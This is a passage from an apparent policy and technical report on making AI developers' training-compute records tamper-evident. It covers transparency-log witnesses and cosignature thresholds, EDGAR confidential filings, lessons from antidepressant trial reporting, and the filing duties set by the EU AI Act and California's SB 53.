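3. If everything is correct, the witness replaces R6 with R8 in its own records, then returns its signature, called a cosignature, with the current time.
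4. The operator attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint and gives it to the developer with the inclusion proof for C.
5. The regulator checks the inclusion proof, the operator's signature and the cosignatures, and accepts the checkpoint only if enough of the witnesses on its list have signed.

The operator can't get the same witness to sign R8′, because there is no consistency proof from R6 to R8′. The witness has to check and save each checkpoint as a single operation. Otherwise, the operator could send R8 and R8′ at the same moment, and both might pass before the witness saved either.

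A witness does little work. It doesn't read the entries, and the checkpoints in Meiklejohn and colleagues' design take up 112 bytes each. By cosigning, the witness states that, at the given time, the largest consistent tree it had seen for that log had that root. Because it hasn't read the entries, its cosignature is no evidence that C is true, or that the developer hasn't also logged a contradictory commitment.

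The witnesses' times also date the commitment without relying on a timestamp authority. If at most two witnesses are dishonest, the regulator can use the third-earliest time. At least one of the three earliest times must come from an honest witness, so the commitment existed by the third.

### How many witnesses have to sign

Dishonest witnesses can sign both trees, so the regulator has to decide how many cosignatures to require. Suppose a log has n witnesses, f of them are dishonest, and everyone accepts a checkpoint with at least k cosignatures. The operator's best plan is to show each tree to half of the honest witnesses and have the dishonest ones sign both. Each honest witness signs once and each dishonest one twice, which gives

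(n − f) + 2f = n + f

cosignatures in total. The operator needs k for each tree, or 2k altogether. The split view therefore fails if 2k is greater than n + f, or

k > (n + f)/2.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. For the log to keep working without them, the honest witnesses must be able to supply all k cosignatures:

k ≤ n − f.

Both conditions can hold only if (n + f)/2 is less than n − f, which simplifies to n > 3f. A log therefore needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one dishonest witness. Syta and colleagues give the same limit for the general problem of getting computers to agree when some are faulty. Möller derived it on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source transparency log, and noted that a 5-out-of-8 rule is weaker than it looks. If two of the eight witnesses are dishonest, the operator can show one tree to three of the honest witnesses and a different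 tree to the other three, then add the two dishonest signatures to both, so that each tree has five.

A simple majority has the same weakness. In January 2025, Dahlberg (2025) suggested that users of a Sigsum log should require 8 cosignatures out of 15. If one witness is dishonest, the operator can show each tree to seven of the 14 honest witnesses, and the dishonest one brings both trees up to eight. With a threshold of 9, both trees would fall one short. In general, a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses, and the log stops if n − k + 1 witnesses refuse to sign or are offline:

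| Cosignatures required out of 15 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 |

Each additional cosignature required means the operator has to corrupt two more witnesses to create a split view, but the log can then keep running with one fewer witness offline. Requiring all 15 would prevent a split view as long as one witness was honest, but any witness could then halt the log by switching off a server.

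Möller thought the 8-out-of-15 rule was a reasonable start but pointed out a flaw. The witnesses were special-purpose devices, and the easiest way to attack one was probably through its software updates. An attacker who could do that could take over all 15 just as easily, so no threshold would help. The formula applies only to witnesses that fail independently, so 15 copies of the same device may be worth little more than one.

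Dahlberg replied that the rule was for users checking signatures, and that monitors should behave differently. The arithmetic supports a stricter threshold for monitors. If there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and the regulator requires k1 cosignatures while the monitors require k2, a split view fails when k1 + k2 is greater than n + f. A regulator that accepts 8 out of 15 cosignatures is safe from one dishonest witness if the monitors raise an alarm when they see fewer than 9, because 8 + 9 is greater than 15 + 1.

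Everyone also has to use the same list of witnesses. If the regulator relied on five witnesses in Europe and the public on five in America, the operator could show each group a different tree even if all ten witnesses were honest. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that their protocol is secure only for people who use the same set, and they leave how to change the set safely to later research. A provenance log that has to last ten years will certainly need to replace some witnesses.

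Ordinary downtime also matters. Meiklejohn and colleagues calculate that each honest witness must be online at least (k + f)/n of the time. For 15 witnesses (n) with one dishonest (f) and a threshold of 9 (k), that is 10/15, or 67%. For four witnesses with one dishonest and a threshold of 3, it is 100%, which they consider unrealistic. The calculation assumes that the number of witnesses online stays at its average, so in a real log they would need to be online somewhat more than this.

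### CVE-2026-49834: one log counted twice

A threshold protects the regulator only if the software counts independent parties. Users of sigstore-go, Sigstore's Go library, could require a file to appear in two or more transparency logs, so that one compromised log wouldn't be enough to deceive anyone. In July 2026, the library's maintainers disclosed that it had counted valid entries without checking that they came from different logs (GitLab, *CVE-2026-49834*, 2026).

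Suppose the regulator requires two logs and the developer controls one. The developer enters the false record in that log twice, at positions 900 and 901. Both entries are valid, so the library counts two and the check passes, even though the record is not in the other log. The same flaw affected rules that required promises from several Certificate Transparency logs.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.2.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) lists its severity as 5.9 out of 10 and rates an attack as complex to carry out. Cosign, the signing tool, was not affected, but only because it never requires more than one log, so its users already lacked the extra protection.

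A regulator could make a similar mistake with witnesses if it counted keys instead of organisations. A company that runs three witnesses would then contribute three cosignatures towards a threshold of nine. The regulator's list should record who runs each witness, and the software should count each operator once.

### Witnesses in late 2026

The software for witnessing is ready, but many of the witnesses are still test services. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announces a library for building logs that supports C2SP witnesses. The announcement also mentions a growing public network of these witnesses. The operator of a new log can apply to have it added to a shared list at witness-network.org, and witnesses that use the list pick up the log automatically.

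The organisations behind these witnesses are fairly cautious about them. According to transparency.dev, Google's team was running a staging witness (one for trials before full service) in 2026 and was still preparing its production witness. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness runs the latest development software, may well have bugs, and won't page anyone if it fails. It also shares a machine with the company's production certificate logs. IPng Networks, a Swiss network operator, offers testing and staging witnesses. It promises to support the testing one until December 2029, with a new key every year, and publishes both a conventional key and a quantum-resistant one.

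Because the keys change every year, a developer with a record to defend in 2036 should save the witnesses' public keys with its other evidence. Otherwise, the regulator may have cosignatures from 2026 but no reliable way to check them.

Sigsum was ahead of most other logs in using witnesses. In January 2025, its users were already choosing among 15 of them. Certificate Transparency has many more users, but browsers accept a certificate based on the logs' promises to include it, without requiring cosignatures from witnesses.

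Rekor v2 is the most relevant log for model provenance, but whether it is witnessed is less clear. When Sigstore launched it in October 2025, it said that witnessing would come soon. The new log handles requests in batches, so it takes a few seconds to reply, which leaves time to contact witnesses first. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a change titled "Enable log witnessing" in the next version of the software, released on 10 November 2025.

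That change lets an operator turn witnessing on, but Sigstore may not have done so for its public log. Sigstore's later update covers performance and compatibility but doesn't mention witnesses. Most users wouldn't benefit yet anyway, because Rekor v1 is still the default. A developer can check whether its own entry is witnessed by looking at the checkpoint in the entry's bundle, where each cosignature appears as an extra line with the witness's name. If the only signature is the log's own, the entry has no protection from a split view.

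### Corrupting a small committee

Brorsson and colleagues argue that a short, fixed and public list of witnesses gives an attacker a list of targets. Existing proposals for messaging apps use about 10 to 50 witnesses, and a government could realistically corrupt most or all of them. The same worry applies to AI developers, particularly if a government wants to protect a national champion and most of the witnesses are domestic companies.

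One proposed solution is to choose a new committee at random from all users in every round and keep its membership secret until it has signed. The operator first sends everyone the checkpoint. Each user then combines a shared random value with their own secret key, and joins the committee if the result is below a set limit. Nobody else can predict who will join, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe until the signatures are released. Users accept the checkpoint if enough committee members have signed it.

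This takes a lot of signatures. By the paper's calculations, with a billion users, a fifth of them inactive, a checkpoint at a standard level of security would need 1,541 signatures if 1% of all users were malicious and 20,537 if 20% were. No committee size works once there are half as many malicious users as honest ones. WhatsApp has enough users for this, but a provenance log with a few hundred developers, auditors and officials doesn't. A developer could also register hundreds of fake users in a log that small.

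For a provenance log, it is more practical to choose witnesses in several countries, with different software and different reasons to take part. With a threshold of 11 out of 15, the attacker would have to control the log, corrupt seven witnesses and keep them quiet. Each corrupt witness would also have signed two contradictory checkpoints, so anyone who later obtained both could prove which witnesses had cheated.

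People who rely on the log can also require a signature from a witness they trust. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that Chrome might require one of the cosignatures to come from Google. A regulator could require its own witness too, but this rules out a split view only if the public also requires that witness's signature. Otherwise, the operator could show the regulator's witness only the false tree, and the witness would sign it in good faith.

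## How a confidential filing fixes a record

A developer that doesn't want its commitment in a public log can file it with a regulator instead. The regulator records the commitment, dates it and keeps it unchanged, tasks that a log operator, a timestamp authority and several witnesses would otherwise share. Everyone else has to trust the regulator to do all three.

EDGAR, the electronic filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is a useful case because the SEC publishes detailed rules for running it. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Public Dissemination Service* (2025), the system handles about 3,000 filings on a quiet day and up to 12,000 on a busy one. The SEC publishes most of them, but companies can ask it to keep some material confidential. EDGAR doesn't collect AI provenance records, so the example here is a hypothetical AI regulator that runs an identical system and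 requires developers to file a commitment within two business days of finishing a training run.

### From login to acceptance message

To file its commitment C, the developer would go through these steps:

1. An employee logs in. Since 15 September 2025, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual*, each person has needed individual credentials from Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service.
2. The employee sends C. EDGAR gives the submission an accession number, made up of the submitter's ten-digit identifier, two digits for the year and a running count.
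3. EDGAR checks the format. The SEC's *Messages Reported by EDGAR* (2025) explains that an error suspends the submission until the filer corrects and resends it, while a warning doesn't.
4. EDGAR sends an acceptance message, usually within two minutes. This is the developer's receipt. The SEC's *Determine the Status of My Filing* (2024) warns that nobody has made an official filing unless this message includes a filing date.

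The developer should save the message immediately, because EDGAR's website shows the status of an accepted filing for only 30 business days.

The accession number is weaker evidence than a log's receipt, because it doesn't depend on what the developer filed. If the agency and the developer later disagree about whether the submission contained C or some other hash, the number is consistent with both claims. EDGAR filings from before 2000 had a "Privacy Enhanced Message" header, but the SEC never implemented its security functions and eventually dropped it, according to the agency's *Webmaster Frequently Asked Questions*. An AI regulator could easily provide stronger evidence by including C in the acceptance message and signing the whole message. The developer would then have the same kind of evidence that a timestamp authority's token provides.

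### The filing date and the acceptance time

EDGAR records two dates for each filing, and they can differ. The acceptance time is when the system accepted the submission, to the second. The filing date is the one that counts for legal deadlines. eCFR's *Date of filing; adjustment of filing date*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, sets the usual cut-off at 5:30 p.m. Eastern time. A submission that starts later counts as filed on the next business day. (Executives reporting stock option grants have until 10 p.m.)

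Suppose the developer must file C by Wednesday 2 October 2024 and starts sending it at 5:40 p.m. that day. EDGAR accepts it at 5:42 and records that acceptance time, but the filing date is 3 October, so the developer is a day late.

The developer can then ask for an earlier filing date. Staff may grant the request if the filer tried in good faith to file on time and technical problems outside its control caused the delay. The SEC's *Request a Filing Date Adjustment* (2024) lists what the filer must supply, including the time of its first attempt, a description of the fault, any emails from EDGAR about the failed attempts, and the harm a refusal would cause it. Staff generally process a request in five to seven business days.

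The SEC rejects any request to change the acceptance time. It is sensible to adjust only the filing date, because fairness sometimes justifies moving a deadline but never requires a false record of when something arrived. If the developer gets its adjustment, the filing date becomes 2 October, while the acceptance time still shows when EDGAR accepted C. A court or auditor checking for backdating should therefore use the acceptance time.

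The two could be much more than a day apart. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2020, staff can hold back a submission they suspect is misleading. If they later accept it, it is dated to the day the filer first tried to submit it. The SEC's *Administration of the Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval System*, which explains the rule, sets no limit on how long staff may take.

### Amendments, corrections and removals

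A company that finds a mistake in its filing normally submits an amendment, which has its own accession number and acceptance time. The original stays on file. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that commented on the 2020 rule, complained that a company that had accidentally filed somebody's personal details couldn't remove them by filing again. This is an advantage for a commitment, because if the developer files C and then tries to replace it with C′, the agency has both, in order.

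The SEC's staff have more power over a filing than the filer does. They can correct errors that they or the system caused, remove a filing submitted under the wrong company's identifier, and redact personal information. They can also take "further appropriate steps" to address unforeseen problems. They don't have to warn the filer first, but they must send a written explanation as soon as practicable. The SEC expects to use these powers rarely and to rely on amendments for most errors.

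An agency needs some power of this kind, but each legitimate correction uses the same access that a corrupt official would need to make a substitution. The filing's header isn't a complete record of what staff have done, because its "date as of change" field gives only the date of the latest correction. If staff corrected a filing in March and again in June, the header would show only the June date.

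Outsiders can fill this gap for public filings. The SEC sends each new filing to paying subscribers as soon as EDGAR accepts it, sends corrections as separate files, and ends the day with a list of everything it has sent. If staff quietly altered a public filing from 2024, it would no longer match subscribers' copies. The subscribers' archives work rather like old checkpoints, though nobody designed the system as a security measure.

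Confidential documents don't have this protection, because the SEC leaves them out of the feed. It stores them internally "for a period of time" and may release some of them later. A developer that has to defend a record in ten years would want a more definite promise, ideally a retention period in the law that required the filing.

### Keeping a filing secret

Companies have several ways to keep information in a filing from the public, and only some of them give the SEC a full copy. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) describes the traditional method, which applies mainly to contracts that a company has to publish. The company files the contract on EDGAR with the sensitive passages blacked out and marked. It also sends the SEC a complete paper copy, explaining why investors don't need the missing parts and which Freedom of Information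 Act (FOIA) exemption covers them. Staff review the application and, if they agree, post an order next to the company's filings, so the public knows that something is missing.

Since 2019, most companies have used a simpler method, blacking out the passages themselves and giving the SEC the complete contract only if staff ask for it. This saves work for everyone, but the SEC often has no complete copy from the time of filing. If staff ask for the contract three years later, they have to trust that the company hasn't changed the hidden passages. The company could have removed this doubt by filing a salted commitment to the complete contract.

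eCFR's *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act* sets out a third procedure for other documents, such as those a company hands over during an inspection. The company marks each page and sends a written request for confidentiality. The SEC doesn't decide whether the document qualifies until somebody asks to see it. The company then has ten calendar days to justify secrecy, and if it misses the deadline it may lose its claim. If the SEC rejects its justification, the company can appeal within the agency and then go to court. The request expires after ten years unless the company renews it.

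A developer that files its full provenance record under rules like these can't be certain that the record will stay secret. It won't get a decision on confidentiality until someone, such as a rival or a journalist, requests the record, and a confidentiality request made in October 2024 lapses in October 2034 unless the developer renews it. The procedure also covers only FOIA requests, so the SEC can still disclose the record in other contexts. A developer that files only C takes much less risk, because the salt protects the record even if the agency publishes the hash.

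### Cheating at a single agency

A filing is good protection against a developer acting alone. A developer that filed nothing in 2024 can't later add a 2024 acceptance time to the agency's computers, and one that filed the true commitment can't replace the agency's copy. Surplus commitments are also easier to find than in a public log, because the agency can list everything filed under the developer's identifier. But it would still have to check filings by subsidiaries and outside filing agents.

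Unlike a log operator, the agency can also demand the record itself and, if it has the right powers, fine a developer that claims to have lost the salt or keep its model off the market.

False filings also carry penalties. Under US law, a person who knowingly makes a material false statement to a federal agency can usually face up to five years in prison, and the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models for giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request. But because a bare hash contains no claim, a developer that files a commitment to a false total has arguably made no false statement until it opens the commitment, perhaps years later. The agency should therefore require each commitment to come with a signed declaration that the record behind it is complete and accurate, so that penalties can apply from the time of filing.

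All of this depends on the agency's honesty and competence. An official who wanted to help the developer could change the acceptance time, replace C with C′, or deny that C ever arrived. The agency could also show C to a court and C′ to a foreign regulator. A log operator that did this would have signed two contradictory checkpoints, but an agency that issues no signed receipts would leave no proof of the fraud. Signed receipts would let a developer protect itself against a careless agency, but they wouldn't protect the public if the two were working together, because the developer would throw away the old receipt.

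Customers and novelists can't see the filing, so if they ask when the developer committed and to what, they have to accept the agency's answer, if the agency is allowed to give one.

### One commitment in Brussels and another in Sacramento

A developer can also cheat by filing different commitments with two honest agencies. Suppose the EU's AI Office and a California state office both accept commitments. The developer files a commitment to 8×10^24 operations with the AI Office, which keeps the model below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It files the true total of 1.2×10^25 with the California office because that is already below the state's threshold of 10^26, so it has no reason to understate the figure there.

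Each agency stores its commitment intact and issues a correct receipt. If the AI Office asks for the record, the developer opens the Brussels commitment and the hash matches. The same check would pass in Sacramento. Comparing the two filings would expose the fraud, but the agencies may not know about each other's filings.

Confidentiality duties make it harder for regulators in different jurisdictions to compare filings. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain under the Act, so a suspicious official in Brussels can't simply send a record to California. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in 2025, exempts the reports it covers from the state's public records act. It lets officials share certain reports, such as those about safety incidents, with the legislature,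 the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include foreign regulators.

There are legal routes around this, all of them somewhat awkward:

- **An agreement between regulators.** Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. If every pair of agencies needs its own agreement, five agencies need ten. Securities regulators have largely avoided this problem with a single multilateral memorandum, which dates from 2002 and has more than 120 signatories.
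- **A detour through Washington.** California could send some reports to the federal government, which could share them with Brussels if it had an agreement. This would be slow, and it would depend on relations between three governments.
- **Consent in advance.** A company that applies to the SEC for confidential treatment of a contract must agree in writing that the SEC may give the information to other government agencies and to Congress. An AI regulator could make the same demand and name foreign regulators explicitly.
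- **A declaration by the developer.** Each agency could require the developer to list every commitment it has filed elsewhere for the same model. A dishonest developer could leave one out, but that would be a false statement in its own right, and easier to prove than a false computation total.

Consent looks the most practical because the regulator can get it from every developer at filing, when the developer has no position in a particular dispute to protect.

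The agencies could also share only the commitments. A salted hash doesn't reveal trade secrets, so they would have a good argument that confidentiality rules allow this, although the fact that a developer has filed at all might be confidential. But two different hashes wouldn't prove that a developer had been dishonest, because an honest developer would use a fresh salt for each filing, and the two agencies' forms probably ask for different details.

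The agencies can solve this with the Merkle tree described earlier, in which L1 was the salted hash of the computation total alone. If both agencies require developers to commit to the total in the same format and with the same salt, L1 will be identical in both filings whenever the total is, even if everything else differs. Brussels and Sacramento can then exchange their values of L1 without showing each other anything else. Matching values show that the developer gave both agencies the same total, though that total could still be false. If the values differ, each agency has a reason to demand an explanation from the developer.

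### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The public's picture can also differ from a single regulator's, even if nobody lies to the regulator. The best evidence comes from medicine. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application. They have to specify their methods in advance, and they later submit the results with raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse.

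Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. They then searched for a journal article about each trial:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, contradicting the FDA | Not published |
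|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

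The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA are especially relevant to provenance records. In each trial, the drug had failed on the main outcome the company specified beforehand, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the planned outcome. The FDA could detect the substituted results, which were effectively surplus, because it had the original plan, but the journals' readers had no earlier commitment to compare them with.

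Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because doctors could have read the FDA's reviews. The agency had put its reviews of the newer drugs on its website and released the older ones under FOIA, but few people look for a regulator's file when they already have a journal article. The FDA's releases were also sometimes incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used files requested from the FDA on six antidepressants. The files lacked the average improvements for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the averages for four of those trials on a company's website.

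Two later changes gave the public some of what the FDA already had. In 2005, leading medical journals began to publish a trial only if the company had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required companies to report results as well. Outsiders can see from the registration that a trial exists, so they can notice if its results never appear.

Reporting improved for newer drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials for the older drugs. (The 2008 table gives 8%, so the 2022 paper must have counted one trial differently.) The exaggeration of the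 drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

The new rules probably explain some of the improvement, but the study can't show how much, because it covers few trials and the newer ones were also about three times as large. In line with this explanation, five negative trials of the drug vilazodone remained unpublished, and none had a registry number. But registration didn't prevent every distortion. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA had judged negative were reported in a journal as having significant results.

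A provenance regulator could end up in the FDA's position. Suppose a developer files the true total of 1.2×10^25 in confidence and publishes a model card that implies a smaller run. The regulator would know that the model card is misleading, but it may have no duty to correct it and no right to publish the true figure. If the regulator held only a commitment, it would know less than the FDA did, because it would have to ask the developer to open the commitment to learn the total.

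### The 2016 intrusion into EDGAR

A regulator that collects secrets from many companies is an attractive target for hackers. According to charges announced by the SEC (2019), a hacker got past the login controls of EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, in 2016 and copied companies' unpublished earnings results. Traders who received the files allegedly traded shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October of that year, and made at least $4.1 million. Fortune (2019) reported that the criminal indictment accused the hackers of stealing thousands of confidential filings.

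Most companies could have avoided the damage. The stolen files were test filings, which companies can send to check that EDGAR will process the real ones. Some companies had used their actual results in these tests, though invented numbers would have worked just as well.

The SEC detected the breach in 2016 but didn't discover the possible illegal trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and it told the public that September. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, conceded, "No system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion" (Clayton (2019), in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*).

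A hacker who stole a file of salted commitments would learn which developers had filed and when, but nothing about their models. Full provenance records would be far more useful to the thief, since they describe the data, methods and computing power behind each model. This is a strong argument for filing only the commitment until the regulator needs the record.

The intrusion is evidence that filings can leak, but it doesn't show that anyone altered one. The traders wanted to read the results, so they had no reason to change them. But an intruder with write access could replace a filing with a different one. If the filing were public, the SEC's subscribers would have old copies of it. If it were confidential, investigators would have to rely on the agency's backups and access records. The DigiNotar intruder tampered with that kind of evidence.

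### Rule 17a-4 and records that stay with the firm

A regulator can avoid building such a store by making each firm keep its own records in a form that is hard to alter. The SEC does this with broker-dealers, which trade shares for customers and themselves. Its rule 17a-4 requires them to keep many kinds of records, often for three or six years, and to produce them immediately when the SEC asks.

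From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares this to burning a CD. In 2022 the SEC added the option of keeping records in an ordinary system with an audit trail.

The audit trail has to include every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to recreate the original, according to the rule in eCFR. Suppose an AI developer kept its computation total in such a system, and a manager changed it from 1.2×10^25 to 8×10^24. An inspector would see both figures, the time of the change and the manager's name. With WORM storage, the manager couldn't change the first figure and would have to add a second record.

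Both methods work well against a careless employee or a single dishonest one. They are weaker against a firm with dishonest management, because the firm runs the system. Its administrators might be able to edit the audit trail, or set a server's clock back to 2024 and create a new trail. WORM storage prevents them from altering a disk, but not from destroying it and writing another. The rule tries to make this harder by requiring firms, where applicable, to number their storage media and record the retention dates on them. Firms must also keep a backup or an equivalent safeguard, and a senior executive or an outside company must promise in writing to give the SEC the records if the firm fails to. An outside company with its own access is the better choice, since it might notice if the records changed.

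Even so, the SEC has no copy from the time the firm made the record to compare with what the firm produces later. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the firm to hash its audit trail every night and send the hash to an anchor. Management could then rewrite only the entries made since the last hash without detection. The same combination of an audit trail and nightly hashes would suit the documentation that developers keep under the EU's Code of Practice, which requires neither unalterable storage nor an audit trail.

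## What AI laws require developers to file

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to send documents to a regulator. None of these laws requires a hash, a trusted timestamp or a receipt that an outsider could check. The US federal government also runs a voluntary scheme, but it hasn't published the terms.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027. The developer in the running example finished training on 30 September 2024, before any of these rules applied. To see what they would require now, suppose that it finished an identical run on 30 September 2026, with the same true total of 1.2×10^25 operations and the same false record of 8×10^24.

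### Notifying the Commission at 10^25 operations

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act currently requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must include information showing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold, so it would normally state the total computation.

The two-week notice period can begin before training does. Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, notes that developers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know early that they will exceed the compute threshold. If managers approved a plan for 1.2×10^25 operations on 15 June 2026, the notice was due by 29 June, two days before the run started. If they instead approved a smaller run and extended it in August, the two weeks began in August. The Commission could tell the two cases apart only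 from planning documents that the company keeps.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides whether the argument is good enough.

For an honest developer above the threshold, this notice is the best evidence any of the laws produces, because an outside body receives a figure within weeks. But a developer that intends to claim 8×10^24, which is below the threshold, sends no notice. The Commission then has no statement that later evidence could contradict and no commitment that could be opened.

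The Commission can still classify such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers other criteria, such as the number of users. It must publish a list of the models in this class, subject to trade secret protection. If a model isn't on the list, a customer learns only that the Commission hasn't classified it, which is weak evidence about the training total.

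### Technical documentation and the training-data summary

Developers must document general-purpose models, even those trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Both of the developer's totals are well above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for such models. To qualify, a model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation, and Annex XI requires it to include the computation used in training. The developer keeps the documentation and gives it to the AI Office or a national authority if asked.

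The developer must also keep the documentation up to date. The Act doesn't expressly require it to keep old versions, so staff could change a figure from 1.2×10^25 to 8×10^24 and describe the change as an update. Signatories of the Code of Practice do promise to keep old versions.

Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, checks their compliance, holds copies of the documentation and deals with the authorities. The Act sets the retention period at ten years from the model's release. If the representative received the documentation in October 2026 and kept it unaltered, a regulator could compare it with the version the developer produces in 2030. This would be useful evidence, but the developer chooses the representative, and the Act doesn't require the representative to record when each version arrived. Developers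 based in the EU don't need a representative, so there may be no second copy of their documentation.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that understates its total training compute as 8×10^24 FLOP therefore also doesn't have to record that figure.

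Every developer of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template asks for the main sources, including large public datasets and the most heavily used websites, but only broad ranges for size. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That is too broad to estimate the training computation from, and readers normally can't tell from the summary whether a particular book was in the data. The developer can also edit the summary on its own website, so anyone who wants to rely on it later should archive a copy.

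The Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. The original run ended in September 2024. If the developer released the model the following spring, it could still have had no documentation when the regulator's letter arrived in October 2026. The developer could write down the total for the first time in July 2027, almost three years after training, without having to show that anyone recorded it at the time.

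### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The Code adds a more substantial filing for models above the threshold. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter give the AI Office a model report by the time they release the model. The report describes the model, how the developer made it, its risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. It is unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

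A developer has to update the report if its safety case weakens, and at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes, and the AI Office should receive it within five business days. The developer writes the date and the list itself, but the AI Office has every earlier version and can compare the versions. This is close to a proper anchor for the report's text, as long as the AI Office keeps reliable records of what it received and when.

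The report doesn't have to include a computation total, however, and a developer claiming 8×10^24 wouldn't send one.

The Commission's first list of the Code's signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it promised to submit model reports but not to fill in the documentation form described at the start or keep old versions of it. Companies outside the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Because most of these documents are confidential, outsiders can't tell how well signatories have kept their promises.

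### What the Commission can demand and what it must delete

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to check these promises. It can demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. An evaluation would show what the model can do, but probably couldn't distinguish a model trained with 8×10^24 operations from one trained with 1.2×10^25. The Commission would need the training logs, chip records and power bills to do that.

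The EU amended the Act shortly before these powers began, through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation kept model developers' core duties but changed who supervises some products. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and an AI system built on it, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing the system (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). Digital Policy Alert dates this change from 2 August. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model will therefore deal with one supervisor instead of possibly several. This gives it fewer chances to tell different agencies different things, but it also leaves fewer official copies to compare.

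Article 78, which protects trade secrets in the authorities' hands, could also make provenance harder to check later. Authorities may request only what they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Suppose the Commission examined the developer's documentation in 2026, found nothing wrong, closed the matter and deleted the file. If new evidence appeared in 2031, the Commission would have to ask the developer for the documentation again and might have nothing from 2026 to compare it with. It could probably keep a salted hash of the file without breaching this rule, but the Act doesn't require it to.

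### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill places heavier duties on large developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

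Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither document has to state how much computation the developer used.

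Developers file two other kinds of document in confidence with the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers must also report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

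Developers submit these filings to Cal OES through a secure online portal. The office's page about the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't mention a receipt, and the law doesn't require one. A developer may send an amended incident report, but the law doesn't specify whether the office must keep the original.

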